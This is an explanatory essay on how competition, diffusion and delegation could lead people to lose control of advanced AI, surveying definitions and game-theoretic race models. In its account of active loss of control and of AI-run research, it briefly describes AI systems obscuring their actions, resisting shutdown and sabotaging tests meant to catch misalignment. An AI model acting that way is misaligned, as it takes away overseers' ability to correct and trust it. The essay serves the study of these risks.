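# Losing control of advanced AI through competition, spread and failed coordination

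## What it means to lose control without a technical failure

In the study of advanced AI, loss of control means that people can no longer direct powerful AI systems, or can no longer direct their own future because of them. Much of the writing on the subject concerns a single machine that acquires the wrong goal and resists correction. People could also lose control less dramatically, as rival developers put speed before safety, powerful systems spread to many holders, and organisations hand over decisions until nobody can take them back. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of these scenarios is.

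*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, includes a fictional case in which people lose control of companies without any software malfunctioning. Competing technology firms sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it direct their staff and then do most of their own work. Goods get cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Some companies insist on keeping people in charge, but they cannot match the prices of their fully automated competitors. Eventually almost every company has either automated itself or shut down. By then, a company that brought back its human managers would go bankrupt.

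### Control of a machine and control of the future

Whether the people in that story have lost control depends on what "control" means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control that policymakers could act on, either in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining control itself. It says people have control when they can choose goals within their reach and dependably bring them about, provided the result was not "a foregone conclusion". Because of that last condition, people do not control the sunrise, even though they want it and get it every day.

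Control in this sense has four requirements:

1. People can set goals, and can drop or replace them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working control loop, meaning some arrangement that senses the state of the world, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
3. They have enough capacity to respond to whatever the world throws at them. Chin and colleagues call this "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.
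4. The parts of the arrangement pull in compatible directions.

A heating system illustrates most of this. Someone picks a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and turns the heater on or off. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Compatibility between parts matters more in organisations. A delivery company does not direct every turn its drivers make, but it keeps control of its deliveries as long as the drivers' aims are compatible with its own where they affect those deliveries.

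None of the four requirements is about commanding a machine, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give some small, real examples. Fake evidence is easy to generate with AI and hard to check, which strains courts. Quickly produced AI-written papers have overwhelmed scientific moderators, and one open-access archive now accepts survey and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review. In these cases, the institutions ran short of capacity even though the text generators did what their users asked.

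This definition is broad enough to cover both an overloaded court and the end of human self-government, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense "have existed for a long time". They therefore qualify the term by asking who has lost control, and at what level. Loss of control in the full sense is the highest level, at which people, as a group, can no longer set goals for their future and reliably achieve them.

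Official documents mostly use a narrower sense, in which people lose control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which similarly refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

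Control can be lost in either the broad or the narrow sense without being lost in the other. Every automated company in the story could have an off switch that works perfectly but that nobody can press without suffering unacceptable losses. A laboratory could also lose control of a program with very little reach, while humanity went on setting and achieving its goals much as before.

The Safety Report distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then stop supervising them, either because they trust the systems or because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow. The 2025 edition added that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more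 than they would otherwise choose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, changes the definition of loss of control. AI systems must still be operating outside anyone's control, but regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", whereas the earlier edition required "no clear path" back. Including cost is an improvement, because a system may have an off switch that would ruin its owner if used. But the 2026 edition moves passive loss of control to a footnote, which describes it as broad adoption that undermines human control through over-reliance on AI, and devotes the section to active loss of control.

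Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, also left passive loss of control out of their scope. They graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence and not a probability. The grade therefore does not apply to a company that cannot afford to switch off its AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active and passive loss of control in one definition. But researchers have put far more effort into the active kind, and there is less evidence on the passive kind.

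### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a system unethically. Both categories direct attention to the faulty system or the malicious user, the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, to cover how technology shapes the incentives and surroundings that people act in.

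The outbreak of the First World War has been used to illustrate this kind of loss of control. Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, which forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive and uncertain governments into a general war, even though the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody had to misuse them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

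A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if any one actor behaved differently. Accidents and misuse don't meet this test, because better behaviour by a particular engineer or criminal would have greatly reduced the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

They then trace the influence in both directions. AI can change the structure, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI helped a rival track submarines and missiles much more closely, that confidence would weaken. Even a defensively minded government would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, which could lead to a war that involved no AI system.

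The structure around AI can also change how AI systems are designed. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

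The word "structural" can mislead readers about blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that to him the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be a poor account of the Uber crash, because particular engineers still made a choice, though incentives explain why they were tempted to make it.

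### The direct and the indirect route

These two directions of influence correspond roughly to two routes by which competition and spread could lead people to lose control. In the direct route, people lose control even though every AI system did what its owner or user asked. In the indirect route, competition or spread makes a technical failure in some system more likely, and that failure does the damage. The story of the automated companies follows the direct route, at least in its first half. The Uber crash is a small-scale example of the indirect route.

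Most models of AI races belong to the indirect route. In these models, developers trade safety for speed, and competition makes a catastrophic technical failure more likely. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, describes the same mechanism, in which a high-stakes race pushes the parties to cut corners on safety. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that if avoiding loss of control takes substantial safety work, intense competition may lower the chance that enough of it gets done.

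Such models are not evidence for the direct route, because the catastrophe in a typical race model would mostly disappear if researchers found a cheap, dependable way to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The automated companies would still undercut the ones with human managers, and probably faster, since people hand more over to software they can rely on. Dafoe's own account is broader than the race models. He argues that competition can erode anything of value that trades off against competitive advantage, including privacy and equality. In the long run, it could pull the future towards whatever competes best, whether or not that is good for people.

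A sceptic might reply that the direct route always involves a hidden technical failure. The *TASRA* story partly supports this. In its second half, people discover that the automated companies have been pursuing objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", and the companies go on to deplete farmland and drinking water. The software had learned those objectives by imitating human business leaders. The story does not settle whether the software was badly trained or did what its owners wanted, in which case the problem was what they wanted.

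Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment, meaning acting as humans intend, does not carry over from individual systems to groups of them. In one study he cites, conformity can drive a whole population of simulated agents to the view opposite to their individual defaults. In another, organisations built from several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann grants that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so the experiments do not settle whether aligned systems can become misaligned as a group. For now, the case for the direct route rests more on economic reasoning and historical analogy than on laboratory results.

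The 2010 "flash crash", which *TASRA* also discusses, is one real event that roughly resembles this kind of loss of control. Trading programs from many companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single company was to blame. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, which they would be unable to do after a loss of control.

### Why sensible actors end up where none of them wants to be

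Both routes involve actors who each behave reasonably and together produce something bad. Economics and game theory have a small vocabulary for this.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who acts. For example, a man who heats his house with damp wood sends smoke to his neighbours. A developer that releases a risky system is in a similar position if the public bears most of the risk.

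In a *collective action problem*, each actor does what is best for itself, but all end up worse off than if they had acted together. At a seated concert, the people in front stand up for a better view, so the people behind them have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, and they see no better than they did sitting down.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. One example is everyone in a country driving on the right. A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. When everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees only backs, so the audience can stay standing all evening even if they would all rather sit.

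In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two flatmates who dislike cleaning may each prefer to do nothing, whether or not the other cleans. Neither cleans, even though both would rather share the work than live in a dirty flat.

A *stag hunt* looks similar but is easier to solve. Each side does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to cooperate, and by defecting if it doesn't. For example, two friends plan to take out a two-person rowing boat at dawn. Each will gladly get up if the other does, but would rather stay in bed than stand alone on the jetty.

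A convincing text message the night before is enough to get the rowers out of bed. A promise does little for the flatmates, because each gains by breaking it even if they believe the other will keep theirs. They need a penalty for not cleaning, or some other change in what cleaning is worth to them. Whether rival AI developers are more like the flatmates or the rowers depends on how they value winning, losing and a shared disaster.

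### Two kinds of spread

People often say that AI is "spreading" without specifying whether they mean diffusion or adoption. *Diffusion* is the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to other developers and holders. *Adoption* is when people and organisations start using AI.

The use of AI can spread faster or more slowly than the ability to build it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. Many firms can thus adopt AI while relying on very few suppliers. Conversely, a dozen laboratories could master a capability that hardly any customer wants.

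Diffusion increases the number of parties who could cause an accident, misuse a system or stay out of an agreement, so it contributes mainly to the indirect route. Adoption creates dependence, which contributes mainly to the direct route. A government could fully succeed in restraining diffusion by limiting control of the most capable systems to a few careful parties, while the rest of the economy still became unable to function without those systems.

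### The chain from racing to irreversibility

The process by which competition and spread could end in a loss of control has four steps.

1. Racing. Rival developers, and the states that back them, put speed before safety because each fears what will happen if the other gets there first.
2. Spread. Followers catch up with the first developer, and users take up what the developers offer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expectation that early adoption brings a lasting advantage is one of the things that shape decisions to deploy AI.
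3. Delegation. Organisations let AI systems make or carry out decisions that people made before. This has begun inside the AI industry itself, where, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes, the leading companies are giving AI agents a growing share of their research.
4. Irreversibility. People come to depend on the arrangement so heavily that undoing it costs more than they can bear, or they no longer have the means to undo it. *TASRA* offers the fossil fuel industry as a mild precedent, since humans built it and now find it very hard to shut down or even to regulate.

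The steps can come in a different order, and a step can be missing. For example, a single developer with no rivals could still sell software that a whole economy comes to rely on. The two routes can also cross at the third step, when delegation leads to a technical failure. The main worry in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is that misaligned agents, once in charge of AI research, could sabotage the tests meant to catch misalignment in their successors. At every step before the last, people could in principle agree to stop, but in the *TASRA* story they never manage to agree on when or how much to slow down while slowing down is still easy.

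## When rivals gain by putting speed before safety

Rival developers may hurry even when they all know that a slower race would be safer, because a developer that slows down alone is more likely to lose. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of this choice. In the simplest ones, each side decides once, without seeing the other's decision. Most of these models belong to the indirect route, and they differ on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make the rivals more careful.

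### Teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The race ends there, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

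A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which gives an expected loss of ε/n. At the Nash equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

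With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution. Four teams choose s = 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster, and with eight teams three quarters do. A small cut in safety improves a team's chances by the same amount however many teams there are. But with more teams, each is less likely to win without the cut, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If enmity fell to 0.5, the four teams would take every precaution.

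More surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When the two teams knew neither capability, the chance of disaster was zero. If each learns its own capability but not the other's, the chance rises to 33%. Weak teams take more risks to gain speed, so the danger is greatest when even the winner is weak. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%. The leader then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, which is very little when the other team is close behind. When enmity is low, making both capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but it is always safest for the teams to know neither.

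Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much skill counts. Suppose each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot (μ = 5, e = 0.5). Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak. When skill counts for less (μ = 1), the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

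In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now compare their systems on public benchmarks, so the case where capabilities are public is probably the better guide. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, because e stops at 1. Later models set the harm from a disaster separately, and much of the dispute about racing is over what happens as that harm grows.

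### Two countries, one decision

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Both are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Holding back therefore means developing AGI more slowly, and one of the two will still build it.

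The country that comes first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B because it can still adopt what its rival built. If both choose the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophes such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

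If Country 2 accelerates, both countries lose c whatever Country 1 does. By accelerating too, Country 1 raises its chance of coming first from x to 0.5. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so Country 1 gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If Country 2 holds back, accelerating raises Country 1's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth the same amount, but Country 1 then loses c, which it would have avoided by holding back too. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, but it is the best reply to a rival that holds back only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

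For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of coming first. The gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Before any shared cost, two countries at the same pace expect 6 each. If only one accelerates, it expects 7.6 and the other 4.4. The table below shows the payoffs with a shared cost of 1, listing Country 1's first in each cell.

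| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 6.6 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. A shared loss of 2 changes these payoffs.

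| c = 2 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

A country that accelerates alone now gets 5.6 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also still an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 2.4 instead of 4. The game is now a stag hunt, or coordination game.

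These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. With c = 2, holding back leaves it 0.4 better off than accelerating if its rival also holds back, and 1.6 worse off if its rival accelerates. It should therefore hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. The confidence it needs equals the gain from accelerating divided by c, so at c = 16 it would need only 10%. A worse catastrophe thus makes restraint easier in this game, although no value of c removes the bad equilibrium.

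The bad equilibrium persists because the model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If a second reckless project added more than 1.6 to the shared cost, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival accelerated. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. In practice, one government might think the first table describes their situation while the other thinks the second does.

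### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Advocates of racing tend to describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this a central tenet of the view and dispute it, arguing that supporters may overestimate the value of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma excludes the second effect, because neither player's choice can influence the other's.

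*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues against two defenders of the view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2024 essay, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people worried about AI safety believe that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is already equivalent to firing a weapon. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

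The post's answer is a game in which two sides each choose to build a superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning with a safe AI is worth W, and losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −W. With probability p, the winner's AI escapes control and both sides get −D. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out and each side's expected payoff is −pD.

If a rival pauses, a side that builds has a 1 − p chance of winning, which is worth W, and a p chance of doom, which is a loss of D. Building has a negative expected value when pD exceeds (1 − p)W, or equivalently, when p exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is Ash's 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

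This formula leaves out how bad losing would be, since nobody loses to a rival that has stopped. The post goes too far when it dismisses Ash's worry about losing for that reason. The fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much each side must trust the other before it pauses. If D = 9W and the chance of doom is 20%, comfortably above the threshold, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. That figure would rise to 62% if losing were three times as bad as winning is good.

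People can also dispute the values. The post treats a ninefold ratio as conservative, and it notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. One reader objected that the gain from winning could exceed the loss from doom, since the winner might shape the whole future, and a leader who hoped to escape ageing might gamble a great deal on winning. If the gain were twice the loss, the threshold would be 67%. If losing were less bad than the post assumes, both sides would prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk is low, and there would be no dilemma.

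Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the possibility that one side is ahead. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of experts, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on how harmful a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win, how large the gap between the two states is, how much the winner takes and how uncertain the technology is.

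| World | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure of winning a race has less reason to start one.

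In another case, one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win without taking risks. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. This outcome, called Subversion, can't occur in a model of two identical countries. It also counts against the expectation that a responsible leader will calm the race.

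Safe Harmony depends on the odd fact that, in the model, a paused state can still win. If the states are evenly matched, one that pauses while its rival races reaches superintelligence first 18% of the time, and does so safely. If pausing meant stopping, a paused state could never win, and racing would always be the better reply to a racing rival. That would leave only Preemption and Trust, much the same choice as in the RAND game.

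Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium today but expect it to grow as people take the risk more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These show concern, but none involved a state slowing down its own developers.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe need not help, although these models imply that it should. In his model, two players can each deploy an AGI of value V at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the player that deployed it gets all of V. Otherwise both players lose D. The leader, who deploys first, expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D.

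A player wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out. The player therefore wants to go first when V > I/π, regardless of the size of the catastrophe, D.

For example, let I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. Each player wants to deploy first if the AGI's value, V, is above 12.5, but deploying is better than nobody deploying only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both hurry to deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5.

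Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the damage from a nuclear war is a reason only against striking, and greater damage deters more. In his AGI race, a player that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway.

Concern about safety can even speed up deployment. Suppose one developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With D = 100, going first now seems to save it an expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Its threshold falls to zero, so it would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the developers most afraid of catastrophe may have the strongest reason to rush, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

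Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. In the first example, a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if the AGI were worth more than 62.5. A regulator could get the leader to apply the same threshold by requiring it to post a bond of twice D, forfeited if it deployed an unsafe system. Tan admits that no company or state could post a bond that size if the potential loss were global ruin. The second option is for the players to guarantee the follower 40% of the prize. This does not depend on punishing anyone after a disaster, but the winner would have to keep the promise once it had overwhelming power.

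Tan's result has a lot in common with RAND's, though the two seem to contradict each other. In the RAND game, too, the shared cost drops out whenever the rival accelerates, which is the right-hand column of both tables. Tan's game consists of that column alone, because a player that waits becomes the follower of a rival that deploys, and there is no outcome in which both wait. Tan makes the same point when he compares the papers, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other is accelerating.

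Tan's result also requires that waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally risky system just as soon. But in his model, safety improves with research time. If one player's restraint gave the other enough time to raise π from 0.8 to 0.85, D would matter again. The threshold for going first would rise from 12.5 to 18.75 with D = 100, and to 75 with D = 1,000.

Tan's starting point is more realistic for a single company planning its next release, because its competitors are already racing and it can't choose a world in which nobody deploys. Two governments able to restrain their own developers do have that option, so the RAND game describes them better. If they fear catastrophe enough, they are in a stag hunt and have ended up in its bad equilibrium, where both race. Tan's reasoning mostly holds there, but the two sides could still act together to stop racing.

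His stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, is harder to accept. Companies release a series of systems over years, and a rival that is months behind can't deploy an equivalent one the next day, so one side's restraint probably gains at least some time. How much time depends partly on what the rivals can see of each other and how they respond. A game with a single simultaneous choice leaves out both factors.

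### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may rush to deploy to gain the advantage of being first, or may wait so that a competitor takes the risk and they can learn from its experience. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Waiting only makes sense if the competitor's mistakes are survivable, so it offers little reassurance about the worst outcomes.

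Extra competitors can also make each firm more careful. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology. Looser restrictions make a player stronger in the contest for the prize, but if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown line, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is more cautious than the loosest one weakens its own position without making anyone safer, so all players end up matching the most reckless one.

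The players in this model can care far more about survival than about winning. Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who faced the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. He later accepted odds of no more than about three in a million, though Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy".

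Suppose the most reckless player values victory at only a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do to it, and a small edge in strength usually decides the contest. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. With more rivals, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to bring victory, but a catastrophe is just as bad. Two players are the worst case, and a single developer would be safer than any of these groups. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which no player imposes any restrictions.

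A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, came to the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the earlier model, players could loosen or tighten their restrictions at no direct cost. In the new one, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. This model seems to describe AI companies better, since researchers and computing power that go into a faster release are not available for safety work.

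The model also has a critical market size, the number of competing firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. With fewer firms, one that reaches AGI can expect to gain despite the danger. Firms race even when the market is above the critical size. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that because the other firms are racing, a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe just the same, so it may as well try to win. The same logic applies in Tan's suicide region, where losing 6 is better than losing 20, but in this model the firms also decide how dangerous the race becomes.

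Competitive pressure may explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe from AI while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders might support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind every firm relieve the pressure on each to give up safety.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research, but in a larger market they make it more dangerous. A government that limited computing power without knowing which kind of market it had could therefore delay AGI but raise the chance that it goes wrong. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a public AI project that puts safety first would also help, because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious. A private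 firm could have a similar effect if it convincingly committed to a slower and safer pace, because its rivals would slow down too, and all of them could end up better off.

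## What changes when rivals can watch and answer each other

In a race that lasts for years, each developer sees some of what the others are doing and can speed up or slow down in response. Unlike a player in a one-shot game, it can therefore offer to hold back as long as its rivals do too.

### Copying the rival's last move

A small game developed by the computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors shows how rivals' responses to each other can matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two companies. In each round, a company moves forward 1 step if it develops safely or 1.5 if it develops unsafely. A safe company earns 1 that round if its rival is also safe and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe company earns 2.4 if its rival is safe and 2 if not. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100,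 and tied companies share it. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance is the fraction of rounds in which it was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, two companies that are always safe get 59 each. If one is unsafe in the first round only and its rival is always safe, the first company wins the whole prize at a 7% risk of a setback, and its expected payoff is about 103. But if the rival starts safe and then copies the first company's previous move, it catches up in the second round and they share the prize. The first company's expected payoff is then only 56, less than the 59 it would have got by staying safe.

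The length of the race matters too. With a maximum of 10%, a five-round race between companies that never change their behaviour is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being unsafe, but they get 54 each if both are unsafe and 55 each if both are safe. Over nine rounds, they get 61 each if both are unsafe and 59 if both are safe, so there is no longer a dilemma and both prefer to be unsafe. These payoffs leave out any harm to the public.

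Han takes an evolutionary approach, studying which strategies become common in a population when the more successful ones spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most common strategy is to be unsafe in every round. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start safe and then copy. When Elias Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the game, they found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions. In an exploratory analysis, people's unsafe choices were associated with the rival's previous move, with being ahead or behind, and with their own first move. The players may have been paying more attention to each other than to the size of the risk.

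### Racing and pacing

In Han's game, a setback hurts only the winner. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead use a shared hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that harms every actor, whoever causes it. Their model works as follows:

1. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress.
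2. A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed rate g, which is more than 0 and less than 1.
3. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

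The firms can race at full speed forever. They can also pace, meaning tied firms advance along the threshold at speed g and a leading firm usually waits for the other. If λ is constant above the threshold, there are three possibilities.

| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

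The lower boundary comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. When both race, each advances faster by 1 − g, but its rival's progress cancels part of the benefit, so its profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, the extra growth is worth the risk and either firm would abandon a pact. The upper boundary applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so a leader that slows to the threshold gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival doesn't.

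In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Measured against their starting profits, two tied firms get 0.40 each if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer to pace. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm slightly in the lead gets 0.340 by slowing down, so it races too. This is a stag hunt, like the RAND game with a large shared cost, except that each firm can now watch the other and respond. Each can pace for as long as the other does and race forever after any breach, and in the middle range this threat is enough to keep both pacing.

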